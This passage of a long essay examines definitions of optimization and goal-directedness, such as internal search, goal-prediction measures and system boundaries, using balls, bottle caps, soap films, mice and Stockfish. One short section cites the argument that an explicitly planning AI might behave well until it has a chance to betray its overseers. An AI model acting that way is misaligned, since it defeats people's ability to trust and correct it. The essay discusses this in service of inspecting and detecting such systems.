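One way to sharpen the test is to require a sensor that can be wrong. If the float in a toilet cistern springs a leak and sinks, it holds the valve open even when the tank is full. A lamp beside a thermostat can make it turn off the heating in a cold room. Nothing comparable can happen to a ball on a slope, because the slope's effect on the ball changes only if the slope or the ball changes. The sharper test therefore excludes the ball, the bubbles and the bottle lid that a spring pulls shut. It includes the cistern, the thermostat and the AI that guards a chess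 set, which Flint's definition had trouble including.

This test separates passive structures from regulators well, but it gives Filan's inspector little help. Almost any controller that reads a camera and moves a robot has a sensor and several possible actions. The inspector wants to know whether the link between them serves some objective, but the test only works if somebody can already tell.

### A description of the wanted state

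Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, required more than persistence. His short essay *Intentions* begins with a ball that rolls down a slope and seems to try to get around obstacles. He compares it with Builder, a simple system that stacks blocks. Builder rebuilds its tower when someone knocks it down, although all it ever does is find blocks and place them on other blocks.

Minsky argues that neither the ball nor Builder has any sense of where it wants to go. Before agreeing that Builder wants a tower, he would check that it contains something like an image or description of one. He uses the term "difference-engine" for a mechanism that contains such a description of a result and persists until it gets that result.

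The description can visibly change what Builder does. If Builder had a picture of a tower three blocks high and someone added a fourth block, it could remove the extra one. Without the picture, nothing would make it stop at three blocks or remove a fourth.

A thermostat with a stored temperature setting meets Minsky's condition although it doesn't search, so his condition is weaker than that of Hubinger and colleagues. The cap, the rock and the ball still fail, but Minsky questions whether the ball's failure matters. He says that the physicist Jean Le Rond d'Alembert showed how to predict a rolling ball perfectly by treating it as a difference-engine whose goal is to reduce its own energy. Minsky concludes that it is futile to ask whether difference-engines "really" want anything.

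This conclusion is too strong for anyone who is going to examine the machine's internals. D'Alembert's description predicts where the ball will go, but that doesn't mean the ball contains a record of a lower energy. An engineer could change Builder's goal by replacing its picture, but the ball has no such picture.

### The ball and the program

The ball is harder to exclude when we compare it with gradient descent. As before, a ball in thick oil obeys $x' = -x/\tau$, where $x$ is its distance from the bottom.

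A program that uses gradient descent to minimize $f(x) = x^2/2$ repeatedly applies the rule

$$x_{n+1} = x_n - \eta\,x_n,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Let $\tau$ be 1 second and $\eta$ be 0.01, and let each step of the program stand for a hundredth of a second. Both start 1 metre from the bottom. After 6.9 seconds, the ball is 1.01 millimetres away and the program's guess is 0.97 millimetres away. Smaller steps would bring the two even closer together.

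Hubinger and colleagues say that learning algorithms are optimizers because they search through possible settings of a network's parameters. Gradient descent is the usual example. If gradient descent searches and a ball rolling into a valley does not, the difference can't be in the paths they take.

Perhaps the difference is that the program stores its objective. But with these settings, the program needs only the instruction "multiply $x$ by 0.99", and $x^2/2$ appears nowhere in it. A forum commenter gives a more useful example, a single line of code that replaces $y$ with

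$$y\left(1.5 - \frac{x y^2}{2}\right).$$

Repeating this line brings $y$ closer to $1/\sqrt{x}$. If $x$ is 4 and the first guess is 0.4, the next three are about 0.472, 0.498 and 0.49998, and the right answer is 0.5. The program never calculates how far its guess is from the answer. The programmer could have derived the rule for improving the guess from an objective, then left the objective out of the program.

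Evolution raises the same difficulty. Hubinger and colleagues use it as a rough analogy for a process that optimizes organisms, but nothing in nature stores a formula for reproductive fitness.

The commenter suggests that the objective need not be written down as long as someone can deduce it fairly easily from the mechanism, without having to simulate the entire process to see where it ends up. This revision is sensible because it includes the one-line program without assigning every rock the goal of doing what it did. But it also weakens the case against counting the ball as an optimizer, because anyone who knows about gravity can look at the valley and deduce that the ball will move towards lower ground.

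Another possible difference is that a search considers alternatives. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski separates processes that try many options and output only the final choice from those that get one attempt. A program designing a bridge can try a thousand bad designs without harm, whereas a guided missile follows a single path on which every turn matters. The ball is more like the missile. But plain gradient descent also moves from one guess to the next, without comparing their scores or rejecting the worse one. Demski still counts such methods as selection because they could try any option, even though they only try nearby ones.

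The slope shows how the score would change nearby, so one could say that the program considers the alternatives all at once. But the ball also responds to the slope. The remaining difference is that the program calculates the slope while gravity simply pushes the ball, and showing why calculation should matter so much takes a separate argument.

### A film that finds short roads

Soap films make the comparison harder still, because people can use them to solve problems. Suppose a planner wants to connect several towns with the shortest total length of road, adding junctions wherever they help. The planner puts a peg for each town between two glass plates, dips the plates in soapy water and lifts them out. The film between the pegs has an energy proportional to its length, so it tends to shrink into a short network.

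Mathematicians call the shortest such network a Steiner tree, and nobody knows a method that finds it quickly for every large set of points. In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, Aaronson tried the experiment with three to seven pegs to see whether soap could do better. He usually got the shortest network with three or four pegs but often didn't with more, and dipping the same pegs again could produce an entirely different film. Sometimes the film left a peg out, and sometimes it took about ten seconds to settle from a poor arrangement into a better one. He compares the films to a rock in a mountain crevice, which doesn't roll uphill first to reach lower ground.

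In *Steiner trees and spanning trees in six-pin soap films*, Dutta, Khastgir and Roy (2008) put six pins at the corners of a regular hexagon. If neighbouring pins are 1 unit apart, the shortest network joining them has a length of 5. Pins 0.32 millimetres thick produced films of length 5, $\sqrt{27}$ (about 5.20) and $\sqrt{28}$ (about 5.29). With pins 0.80 millimetres thick, the most common film had a length of $1+\sqrt{19}$ (about 5.36), 7% longer than the shortest network. Pins of 2.6 millimetres or more produced films that ran straight from pin to pin with no extra junctions.

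The film could still be searching despite these failures. Gradient descent also gets stuck where every small change makes things worse, and the internal-search definition doesn't require the system to find the best option. The film even solves a new problem when someone moves the pegs.

Some researchers would ask whether the process runs on a model or on the thing itself. A route planner tries roads on a map, whereas water actually flows downhill. By this test, a soap film stretched between pegs on the planner's desk is part of a search, because the pegs stand for towns and no one has built a road yet. An identical film in a child's toy is not, because it doesn't model anything. The test explains why the planner's film seems more like a computer, but it also means that we cannot tell whether a film is part of a search by examining the film alone.

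A search doesn't need a model, either. Suppose someone wants to find the heaviest rock in a pile, up to a certain weight. They can weigh every rock, enter the weights in a spreadsheet and use it to find the best one. Or they can compare the rocks directly on a balance, throwing away any that are too heavy and keeping the best so far. The steps are nearly the same, and both methods are clearly searches, though the second doesn't use a model of the rocks.

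In both versions, someone or something compares candidates and keeps the better one. If the planner dips the plates twenty times, measures each film and keeps the shortest, the planner and the apparatus together are also searching in this sense, though a single film is not. This is probably the clearest criterion, but it excludes plain gradient descent, which is hard to accept in a definition designed to describe what training does to neural networks.

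The remaining option is to say the ball and the film do search, but in a very limited way. The internal-search definition would then have the same false positive as Flint's. It would still exclude the bottle cap, which neither moves through alternatives nor compares them, so it handles the cap more reliably than the ball.

### Trees, missiles and landers

The definition also excludes things that steer well without searching. Demski describes plants as very complex thermostats, which achieve complicated goals in complicated environments without any apparent stored target. Flint notes that a tree cut down at the base can sprout a new trunk. Hubinger and colleagues accept that plants do not count as optimizers. In their view, most organisms aren't trying to achieve anything and follow rules of thumb that evolution selected.

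Demski's missile is a harder case for this definition. It may track an aircraft with a simple model of where the aircraft is going and use formulas to calculate how to turn. It represents its objective and reasons about how to achieve it, but if it never searches, it has no goal under this definition, even though it seems to have the goal of hitting the aircraft.

| System | Can sense and act? | Describes the wanted state? | Searches? |
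|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | No |
| Ball in a valley | Only if the slope counts as sensed | No | Disputed |
| Growing tree | Yes | Not apparently | No |
| Thermostat with a setting | Yes | Yes | No |
| Missile guided by formulas | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Trained networks can be like the missile. The post *malign generalization without internal search* considers an agent that learns different rules of thumb for different situations and switches between them. Suppose it learns to land a spacecraft on a pad that is always red in training. One of its rules might fire the thrusters according to where the red ground is. If the real pad is grey and there is a red rock nearby, the agent could land skilfully on the rock. It would steer towards the wrong place as competently as a planner with the wrong objective, but a check for internal search would miss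 it.

People may be another false negative. *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* argues that humans clearly fail the definition because most of our optimizing is implicit, although humans are supposed to be the standard example. "Clearly" is too strong, since a Go player who imagines several moves and picks the best one is searching in the ordinary sense. But a strong player may see the right move immediately, and a poet may write each line without considering alternatives. If the definition depends on what someone is doing at a given moment, the player could be an optimizer on one move and not on the next.

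In other cases it is unclear whether the system searches at all. One kind of game-playing network estimates the future score for each move, and the program picks the move with the highest estimate. In a forum discussion, one of the paper's authors thought this might count as rudimentary optimization, but was unsure. Another kind learns which moves to make without scoring them by their results. The author thought this kind might not count, even though it can play the same game.

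If picking the highest of a few numbers is enough, the definition has a false positive as well. An image classifier may score 1,000 possible labels and return the highest-scoring one. This looks like a search through 1,000 outputs, although Hubinger and colleagues present image classifiers as networks that generally do not optimize. The definition as they state it doesn't mention results, so it doesn't support the reply that the classifier's scores measure how well a label fits the picture, not how good the results of choosing it would be.

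Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a note that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for what worries them, a system that pushes towards a coherent but unsafe objective. One of them later defended the focus on search, with fairly low confidence, arguing that a searcher will still pick something that scores well when its input is very unfamiliar, while other controllers are more likely to stop working. A critic had already pointed out that a searcher may depend on a learned model of the world. If that model is wrong in the new situation, the searcher's choices may not serve its objective either.

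Demski gives a better reason for keeping the narrow category. A system that plans explicitly might work out that it should behave well until it has a chance to do something else. A controller without search couldn't plan a betrayal in this way, so looking for search is useful to an inspector worried about planned deception. A negative result would not rule out serious harm by other means.

### Reading it off the mechanism

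An inspector can check for search without running the system when people have designed the network to search. Hubinger and colleagues mention TreeQN, a game-playing network with a built-in procedure for looking ahead along branching sequences of actions. Its designers can point to the branches and to the values the network gives them. They could also change one of these values, and if the network then chose a different action, that would show it was using them.

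Hubinger and colleagues thought a network could learn to search by itself, partly because earlier research had shown that networks can learn optimization algorithms. The candidates and objective in such a network would not be labeled, so an inspector would have to find the candidates and scores among its internal numbers before doing the same experiment.

In a later review of his bottle cap post, Filan said he still regarded agency as a mechanical fact about how a system works. He thought the post's main contribution was to ask for a definition that avoided its counterexamples. He knew of no such definition that people could check from a controller's mechanism. The internal-search definition is about mechanisms, as he wanted, but two people with the full source code of the one-line program could still disagree about whether the program represents an objective.

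## Definitions by how well a goal predicts behaviour

Goal-prediction definitions count a system as an optimizer if assuming it has a goal predicts its behaviour well, so they don't require finding an objective in a program's instructions. The idea comes from the philosophy of mind. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting how something will behave.

The physical stance predicts a thing's behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that the thing works as its designer intended, so people can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If someone fills the clock with liquid helium, that assumption fails and they have to go back to physics. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation,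 and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. This works well for people and most other mammals, and even for a clam, which we can predict will keep its shell closed until it believes the danger has passed. Dennett argues that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way, across many situations, really does have beliefs and desires.

However, the strategy also works perfectly for furniture. Dennett imagines a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. We predict that it will stay put, and it does. Similarly, we could say that a rock on a beach wants to remain a rock, or that a rock on a hillside wants to roll downhill. Two other goals fit any object's behaviour. One is to do exactly what the object did. The other gives zero reward everywhere, so all behaviour is equally good.

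Dennett disqualifies the lectern because we learn nothing new about it by taking the intentional stance. We already knew that it would do nothing, and we made up beliefs and desires to match. With people, animals and computers, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to make a prediction. The usual fix is therefore to count something as an optimizer only if ascribing a goal to it predicts its behaviour better, or describes that behaviour more briefly, than a mechanical account does. Yudkowsky's simplicity condition, which excluded the bottle cap, is one version of this requirement.

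### Agents, devices and a rock

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this comparison into a calculation. They describe a "device" by a rule that gives its next output in each situation, and an "agent" by a goal, assuming that it usually takes the best action for that goal. If the two kinds of description start out equally likely, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

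$M_g$ is the average probability that the agent descriptions give to the observed behaviour, weighted towards goals that were more plausible beforehand. $M_d$ is the same average for the device descriptions.

One test of this approach used a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle could be an agent trying to reach one of the balloons, or a device reacting only to its last move and whatever was in front of it. When it went in circles for 25 steps, the odds in favour of a device were more than 200 million to 1. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds in favour of an agent were about 900 to 1. The odds in favour of an agent were higher still, at almost 100,000 to 1, when it took 66 steps to wander to a distant balloon it could have reached in 36, because reaching such a difficult place was strong enough evidence of a goal to outweigh the detours.

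Orseau and colleagues did not try a rock, but we can apply their formulas to one. Suppose the system can stay where it is or move in any of four directions, and the rock stays put for 20 steps. Their devices start with no idea which of the five outputs to expect and learn from the record, which gives

$$M_d = \frac{4!\,20!}{24!} = \frac{1}{10{,}626}.$$

If the only possible goals are four distant balloons, each with one best first move, the rock makes the wrong choice 20 times in a row. The formula for agents then gives $M_g = \frac{1}{21}\times\left(\frac14\right)^{20}$, and the probability that the rock is an agent is about one in two billion.

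Suppose we add "stay here" as a fifth goal, with the same weight as the others. The rock's behaviour fits this goal perfectly, so $M_g$ rises to about $\frac15\times\frac1{21} = \frac1{105}$. The probability that the rock is an agent becomes 99%.

This happens because the goal fixes the prediction from the start, whereas under the device descriptions the prediction has to be learned from the observations. A fairer comparison would include equally definite mechanical rules, such as "it nearly always stays put" and "it nearly always moves north". With one such rule for each of the five outputs, and the same allowance for mistakes, $M_d$ is also about 1/105 and the probability of an agent is 1/2. Watching the rock for longer will not change this probability, because the goal and the rule give the same prediction at every step.

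Both descriptions predict the rock's behaviour equally well, so only the prior can favour one over the other. If saying that the rock wants to stay takes 10 more bits than saying that it stays, and each extra bit halves the prior, the probability that the rock is an agent falls to about 0.1%. The repair therefore gives the right answer for the rock, but only because the mechanical description is shorter.

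The choice of prior also matters for more complicated systems. Orseau and colleagues consider one that gives less weight to longer programs, regardless of how fast they run. Under this prior, any agent can be redescribed as a device by including a program that works out the best action for a goal, which lengthens the description by only a fixed number of bits. To widen the gap between the two descriptions, they suggest also penalizing devices for computing time. But if agents' planning time isn't penalized, everything may start to look like an agent, so they suggest penalizing long goals twice as heavily. These adjustments are reasonable, but the observer has to choose them, and Orseau and colleagues accept this by presenting the result as a subjective probability that depends on the observer's background knowledge.

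### Stockfish and the mountain

The repair is more convincing when the goal is far away. Stockfish is a chess program that plays better than any human. Someone watching it play an amateur can be confident it will win, even if they can't predict its next move.

The goal of winning also helps predict individual moves. Dennett points out that a player usually has many legal moves, but only about half a dozen worth considering. If the goal narrows 32 legal moves down to 4, it saves $\log_2(32/4) = 3$ bits per move, or 120 bits over a 40-move game. That is easily more than the number of bits needed to state "it is trying to win", at least for someone who already knows the rules of chess. A full copy of the program would predict every move exactly, but it is many millions of bits long.

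The best way to predict the path of a ball rolling down a mountain full of pits is to follow the local slope and the ball's momentum until it gets stuck. If we assumed that the ball wanted to reach the foot of the mountain, we would wrongly expect it to steer around the pits. We could instead give it the goal of moving downhill at each moment, but that only restates the effect of the slope.

Orseau and colleagues make a similar point about a falling stone. Saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A position that may arise thirty moves later can explain a move by the chess engine Stockfish, whereas the path of a ball rolling in a valley depends only on its present velocity and the ground beneath it.

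The goal-prediction definition can count a system as an optimizer even if it doesn't search. For example, AlphaGo, a Go program, includes a network that can play well without looking ahead. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but the description "it wants to win at Go" is short. Networks of this kind caused trouble for the internal-search definition.

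The test is less decisive for a ball in a smooth valley with no pits, because "it will end up at the bottom" and the prediction from the slope are both correct from any starting point within the basin. In *Goal-directedness*, a researcher beginning a project on the subject remarks that saying a ball "wants" to accelerate towards the ground is roughly as simple as describing its fall. Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on the borderline because the rule "heat the room when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple.

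### A goal for every behaviour

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) examine what happens if we drop the comparison with mechanics and ask only whether a goal fits a system's behaviour. They imagine a theorist who knows how the system would respond to any series of inputs and looks for combinations of goals and beliefs that would make those responses the best possible.

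They represent each combination by a "teleo-environment", an imaginary world that takes in the system's outputs, sends back inputs, and sometimes registers a success, which the system may not be able to detect. The system's goal is to maximize the probability of at least one success. The imaginary world need not resemble the real one, because it represents the beliefs the theorist attributes to the system.

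Every system fits some teleo-environment, even if only one where its behaviour doesn't affect its chance of success. For a deterministic system, there is always a teleo-environment in which its actual behaviour is the *only* best behaviour. For a rock, this could be an environment where each step brings success with probability 1/2 until the rock moves, after which success is impossible. The rock is certain to succeed eventually if it stays forever, but has only a $1 - 2^{-n}$ chance if it leaves after $n$ steps, so a perfectly rational rock with these beliefs would never move.

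Requiring a system's beliefs to stay consistent over time does not exclude the rock. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a behaviour is the best for one teleo-environment, its continuation is the best for an updated version. The update follows Bayes' theorem, with the added assumption that the system has not succeeded yet, because otherwise nothing it did next would matter. The rock passes easily because its imaginary world is the same after each step without a success.

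Random behaviour is never the only best behaviour for a goal, because it mixes several deterministic ones that would do just as well. So if an optimizer's behaviour had to be the only best one for some goal, the rock would count as an optimizer, but a poker player who tossed a coin to decide when to bluff would not. McGregor and colleagues present their result, "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", as a challenge for approaches like that of Orseau and colleagues, which try to identify agents from their behaviour. They do not propose the uniqueness requirement as a definition.

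The theorem means that the test cannot be just whether a suitable goal exists. This is less of a problem for Orseau and colleagues, because they also ask how plausible the goal was beforehand, and the rock's imaginary world is very contrived. McGregor and colleagues say that their framework cannot yet rank natural goals and beliefs above contrived ones.

### Scoring a goal against chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares the goal's predictions with those of random choice instead of those of a mechanical description. The resulting score is called maximum entropy goal-directedness. In the paper's main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid, with cheese equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse observes which side the cheese is on and then goes left or right.

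To find out what a goal predicts, they consider every level of competence the mouse could have. For each level, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so as not to assume anything else about the mouse. For a single decision, this means choosing each option $d$ in situation $s$ with probability

$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) \propto e^{\beta\,U(d,s)},$$

where $U(d,s)$ is the expected utility of the option and $\beta$ measures how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. If $\beta$ is zero, the mouse chooses at random. With $n$ options, the score of the actual behaviour $\pi$ is

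$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\ln \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \ln \frac1n\right].$$

Suppose getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1, and the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting value of $\beta$ is $\ln 2$, which gives the two options weights of 2 and 1/2, and so probabilities of 80% and 20%. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids it gets the same score, because the score measures how far the mouse's behaviour is from chance in either direction.

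This measure can rule out two of the rock's trivial goals. If the reward is zero everywhere, every $\beta$ predicts a random choice, so the goal does no better than chance and scores 0. To exclude the goal of doing exactly what the system did, MacDermott and colleagues recommend scoring only goals about things other than the system's own actions, such as where the cheese ends up.

They also prove that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. If every action leads to the same expected utility, the most random way to achieve that utility is to act at random, so assuming the goal gives the same predictions as not assuming it.

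The table applies the formula to some passive objects. MacDermott and colleagues calculated the first two scores, and the others follow from the same formula.

| System | Goal | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse that always goes to the cheese | Get the cheese | 0.69 |
| Mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time | Get the cheese | 0.19 |
| Ball that rolls left wherever the cheese is | Get the cheese | 0 |
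| The same ball | Be on the left | 0.69 |
| Ball released on either side of a valley | Get to the bottom | 0.69 |
| Bottle cap, with "on" and "off" as its options | Keep the water in | 0.69 |
| Bottle cap, with "on" as its only option | Any goal | 0 |

A ball that always rolls left gets the cheese half the time, but it scores zero for the goal of getting the cheese because its movement doesn't depend on where the cheese is. This is a good result, and we would not have got it by checking whether the ball could affect the outcome.

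However, the ball in the valley gets the same score as the perfect mouse. It rolls left from the right-hand slope and right from the left-hand slope, just as the mouse turns towards the cheese. The zero result doesn't exclude the ball, because its direction affects whether it reaches the bottom. The measure also doesn't account for whether the slope alone would predict the ball's direction, which is what distinguished the ball from Stockfish.

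The cap's score depends entirely on whether "off" is one of its options, and the formula doesn't specify whether it is. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends heavily on the choice of variables. They recommend treating it as a measure of the evidence of goals that those variables provide, and warn that a low score doesn't establish that a system has no goals. Their measure is therefore better for comparing similar systems, such as two mice, than for deciding whether a ball has goals as a mouse does.

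### The cheese-craving stone

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* criticizes the measure by replacing the mouse with a stone whose supposed goal is to get cheese. The stone can't move, so its best possible behaviour is the same as random behaviour. The same is true of a mouse in a grid with no cheese, since every way of moving is equally good. The paper concludes from the second case that, without further qualification, the definition makes every agent goal-directed towards anything it can't influence.

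The zero result already answers this. The stone can't affect whether it gets the cheese, and the mouse can't obtain cheese that isn't there, so both score zero. The paper concedes that the result "may thus already account for" the stone, but objects in a footnote that zero is also the highest score available when there is no cheese, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards it. This is true but harmless, because a score of zero shows no goal-directedness even when it is the highest available.

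The paper then replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. If the goal is only to end up in the black hole, both choices have the same utility, so every value of $\beta$ predicts a 50% chance of each, and the score is zero whatever route the mouse takes. The paper expresses doubt that the zero result applies here, because the mouse's choices could still lead through different states. But the choice affects the score only if we change the goal, for example to reaching the black hole quickly.

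A more serious objection is that the mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. All three goals predict the same moves in the original grid, so they get the same score, and the zero result doesn't help because the mouse can affect all of them. Offering it a biscuit might separate hunger from a taste for cheese. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing a system's circumstances, as Kenton and others do in a causal test, might distinguish true goals from ones that only happened to fit. Some finer distinctions will always remain untested, which is a reason to state which goals were compared, but it isn't enough to support the paper's conclusion that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

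### Bubbles and source code

The commenter who compared bubbles in boiling water with bacteria, and held that optimizers exist only in the observer's mind, also made an argument about sympathy. Nobody hesitates to turn off the stove, because we can simulate bubbles from known equations and make more whenever we like. The commenter suggested that if we understood a worm equally well, its squirming might seem more like the wiggling of a bubble than the suffering of a person.

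This mixes up whether something deserves sympathy with whether it optimizes. Filan's reply about the UCB algorithm concerns only optimization. A standard version of UCB chooses between slot machines by calculating

$$\text{average payoff so far} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}}$$

for each machine, where $t$ is the total number of plays and $n$ is the number on that machine. It then plays the machine with the highest result. Suppose that after 100 plays, machine A has paid an average of 0.6 over 80 plays and machine B has paid 0.4 over 20. Their results are 0.94 and 1.08, so the algorithm plays B next.

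Anyone with a calculator can predict which machine the algorithm will choose without assuming that it has a goal. But the formula is still a way of getting high payoffs, because its first term favours machines that have paid well and its second favours machines that might pay well but have had few tries. Filan's example therefore refutes the claim that full understanding makes optimization disappear. It doesn't explain why bubbles are different from the algorithm, since their movement also follows from known equations.

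Filan's worry about Yudkowsky's simplicity condition applies to any definition that requires a goal to predict behaviour better than a mechanical account does. Someone who has a program's source code can compute its behaviour mechanically, so under such a definition the program is no longer an optimizer for that person. Describing Stockfish mechanically takes many bits for someone who has to write out all its code, but no extra bits for someone who already has the code, so assuming that Stockfish has the goal of winning saves the second person nothing.

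Dennett discusses a similar objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians able to predict everything people do by tracking their particles. To the Martians, we might seem to have no beliefs. Dennett replies that they would be missing a real pattern. They could predict the exact finger movements of a stockbroker phoning in an order for 500 shares of General Motors, yet fail to notice that countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett concludes that we can choose whether to use the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact.

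This is a good answer for Stockfish. A different version of the program might choose different moves in many positions and still beat the amateur, and having the source code of one version doesn't make that pattern less real. But the same answer lets the ball in the valley count as an optimizer again. Balls from many starting points take different paths to the bottom, and this pattern exists however much physics the observer knows.

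A definition based on how well a goal predicts behaviour can exclude a ball in a valley by requiring the goal to predict better than the available mechanical description. But then whether something counts as an optimizer depends on what the observer knows. *Goal-directedness* notes that falling objects became much easier to explain once people had the idea of gravity, so by this standard they may have been better candidates for having goals before that. If the goal only has to predict well, the observer's knowledge of physics no longer matters, but the ball counts as an optimizer.

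Filan's objection is weaker in the situation that worried him most, where an inspector wants to judge a controller before running it. Working out what the controller will do from its source code usually means running or simulating it. Knowing its goal would still be useful, because the inspector could predict roughly where it was heading without working out every step. But Orseau and colleagues infer goals from a record of what a system has done, and MacDermott and colleagues need to try out behaviour in the system's environment, so either method gives the inspector evidence of a goal only after the controller has acted, at least in a test.

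## How the verdict changes with the system boundary

A test of a cleaning controller involves a robot, a room and some dirt. Whoever runs the test has to decide which of these belong to the system and which belong to its surroundings. Moving this system boundary can change whether the system counts as an optimizer under a given definition, even if the objects themselves stay the same.

### One cap, four boundaries

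Suppose a bottle of water stands on a kitchen table. Its owner drinks from it, screws the cap back on and refills it at the tap. Other people in the house occasionally do the same. The goal is for a bottle of water to be on the table at the end of the year, and it almost certainly will be.

At each boundary, the comparison removes everything inside at once. The probabilities are invented.

| Inside the boundary | Chance of the goal without it | Comparison | Convergence |
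|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | 15/16 | 0.1 bits | No, because the water is outside |
| Cap, bottle and water | 3/4 | 0.4 bits | No, because spilled water stays spilled |
| These and the drinker | 1/8 | 3 bits | Yes |
| These and the rest of the household | 1/1024 | 10 bits | Yes, from more starting states |

In the office, where nobody refilled the bottle, the cap scored 10 bits. When a drinker keeps refilling the bottle, the cap scores almost nothing, because the drinker would do so even without it. The cap and bottle together score slightly more, since without them the drinker would have to find another bottle. Removing the drinker as well raises the score further, and removing everyone who could take over raises it again.

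A narrow boundary leaves the backups outside, where they make up for whatever is missing, just as Shin Jinseo would for the Go player.

The convergence column changes for a different reason. A description of the cap alone can't specify the target, because it has no states in which water is in or out of a bottle. Adding the bottle and the water gives Flint's original case. Including the drinker, who can stand a fallen bottle up and refill it, expands the basin to contain many states outside the target set. Including the household adds states in which the drinker is ill or away.

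Each row in this table describes a different system. From the third row on, the cap is part of a system that converges, as Bedau's marble was when it sat inside an organ of balance, but the cap itself never becomes an optimizer. It isn't a necessary part either, because the drinker can keep an open bottle full. A wider boundary would also include the factory and the designer.

### The ball and the heat it leaves behind

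For the ball, absence is again not a useful baseline, so the baseline is a random arrangement of whatever is inside the boundary. The goal is for the ball to end up at the spot that is now the lowest point.

| Inside the boundary | Comparison with a random arrangement | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0 bits, because it rolls down from anywhere in the valley | Incomplete, because the ground that guides it is outside |
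| Ball and valley | 6 bits, if the lowest point could be in any of 64 places | Yes |
| Ball, valley and every molecule that friction warms | Enormous, because random arrangements almost never contain a ball | No |

The two definitions disagree most in the last row, where the convergence disappears. To see why, suppose the valley is a smooth bowl shape and friction slows the ball in proportion to its speed:

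$$x'' = -\omega^2 x - \gamma x'.$$

Here $\omega$ depends on the steepness of the valley and $\gamma$ on the friction. Someone can draw a patch on a graph of position against velocity and follow every state in it. The area of the patch shrinks as

$$A(t) = A(0)\,e^{-\gamma t}.$$

If $\gamma$ is 1 per second, the patch contracts by 10 bits in 6.9 seconds, the same as for the ball in thick oil. If $\gamma$ is zero, the area never changes, so friction causes all the contraction.

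But friction is the combined effect of countless collisions between molecules, and each collision obeys reversible laws. By Liouville's theorem, if the description of a closed system includes the position and momentum of every particle, a set of its states keeps the same volume as the system evolves, even if the set stretches into long, thin threads.

Balls that start at different points in the valley all end at the bottom, but the warmed ground still differs according to where they started. In a much simplified version, a ball that starts on the left leaves the left slope slightly warm, and one that starts on the right leaves the right slope slightly warm.

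The complete description also includes states from which the ball leaves the bottom of the valley. If every molecule reversed its velocity just after the ball stopped, the ground would push the ball back up the slope. The laws of motion allow such states, though they are extremely rare.

For a given total energy, nearly all states of the whole system of ball, ground and air have the ball at or very near the bottom of the valley, because heat can spread among molecules in so many ways. At 20 °C, the 4 joules from a 200-gram ball descending 2 metres add about $1.4\times10^{21}$ bits of entropy to the ground and air, compared with the 10 bits that the ball's position and velocity lose. The target set therefore fills almost the entire basin, and the contraction is practically zero. Flint similarly argues that the universe as a whole is not an optimizing system, or is at most an extremely weak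 one, because nearly all its possible configurations are already close to maximum disorder.

### Can a closed system optimize?

A commenter on Flint's essay argued from entropy that no closed physical system meets its definition. Flint requires the system to be physically closed so that the optimization can't come from something outside it. But the entropy of a closed system doesn't fall, so its target set can never be smaller than its basin.

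Flint's tree takes in sunlight and gives off heat, so a defender might reply that it was never a closed system. The commenter therefore suggests a sealed box of soil, air and fungal spores. As a mushroom grows, the number of possible arrangements of the box's atoms increases. The set of possible states might still shrink under a description that treats mushrooms as special, but the commenter sees no rigorous way to construct one.

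Flint had suggested assuming an outside power source, or asking only what a system does up to some fixed time. Another commenter improved the first suggestion by adding somewhere for the entropy to go. A system that contracts by 10 bits must then export at least 10 bits of entropy. At 20 °C, discarding a bit as heat takes at least $2.8\times10^{-21}$ joules, so the ball's 4 joules are more than enough to discard all 10.

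This repair works, but it weakens "closed" to mean that everything that does the steering is inside the boundary, while power and waste heat may cross it. Applying this definition requires distinguishing steering from flows of power and waste heat.

Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, uses Maxwell's demon to show how much depends on where the system boundary is drawn. The demon is an imaginary creature that works a small door between two chambers of gas. It lets molecules pass from right to left but never back, so eventually they are all on the left. If there are 100 molecules and each was equally likely to start on either side, the gas loses 100 bits of entropy.

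If the demon is outside the boundary, the gas converges, and Samengo thinks it is rather accurate to say that the gas wants to shrink. If the demon and its memory are inside, the entropy stays constant, because the memory now records where each molecule started. She concludes that goal-directed behaviour always corresponds to an open subsystem whose entropy falls, and that observers tailor the boundary to fit. On her account, plants grow because people define a plant as the material that grows each spring and leave out the dirt on the ground each autumn.

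Her criterion excludes the capped bottle, since the water inside gets no more orderly, but it includes a cooling cup of tea. When 250 grams of tea cool from 80 °C to 20 °C, the tea loses about 195 joules per kelvin of entropy, or $2\times10^{25}$ bits, while the room gains slightly more. Anyone who draws the boundary around the tea can say its goal is to reach room temperature.

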